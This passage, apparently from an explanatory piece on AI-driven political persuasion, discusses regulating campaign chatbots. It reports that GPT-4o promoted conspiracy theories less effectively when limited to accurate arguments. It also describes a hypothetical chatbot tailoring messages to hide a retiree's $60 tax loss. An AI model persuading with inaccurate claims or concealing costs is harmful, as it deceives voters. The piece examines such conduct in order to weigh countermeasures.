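The measure in the last row has little to do with tailoring, but it may matter most for what voters believe. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. No experiment suggests that banning profiles would have nearly as large an effect.

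The retiree's missing $60 is harder to deal with. A ban on profiles would stop the campaign from working out her loss in order to hide it, but also from telling her about it. With a label, she would know that the message is tailored, but not what it leaves out. A more direct rule would require any campaign chatbot to give her the full cost and benefit, as far as it can work them out, when she asks how the tax would affect her. American courts might reject such a law as compelled speech, but an AI company could still require the same disclosure from campaigns that use its model.
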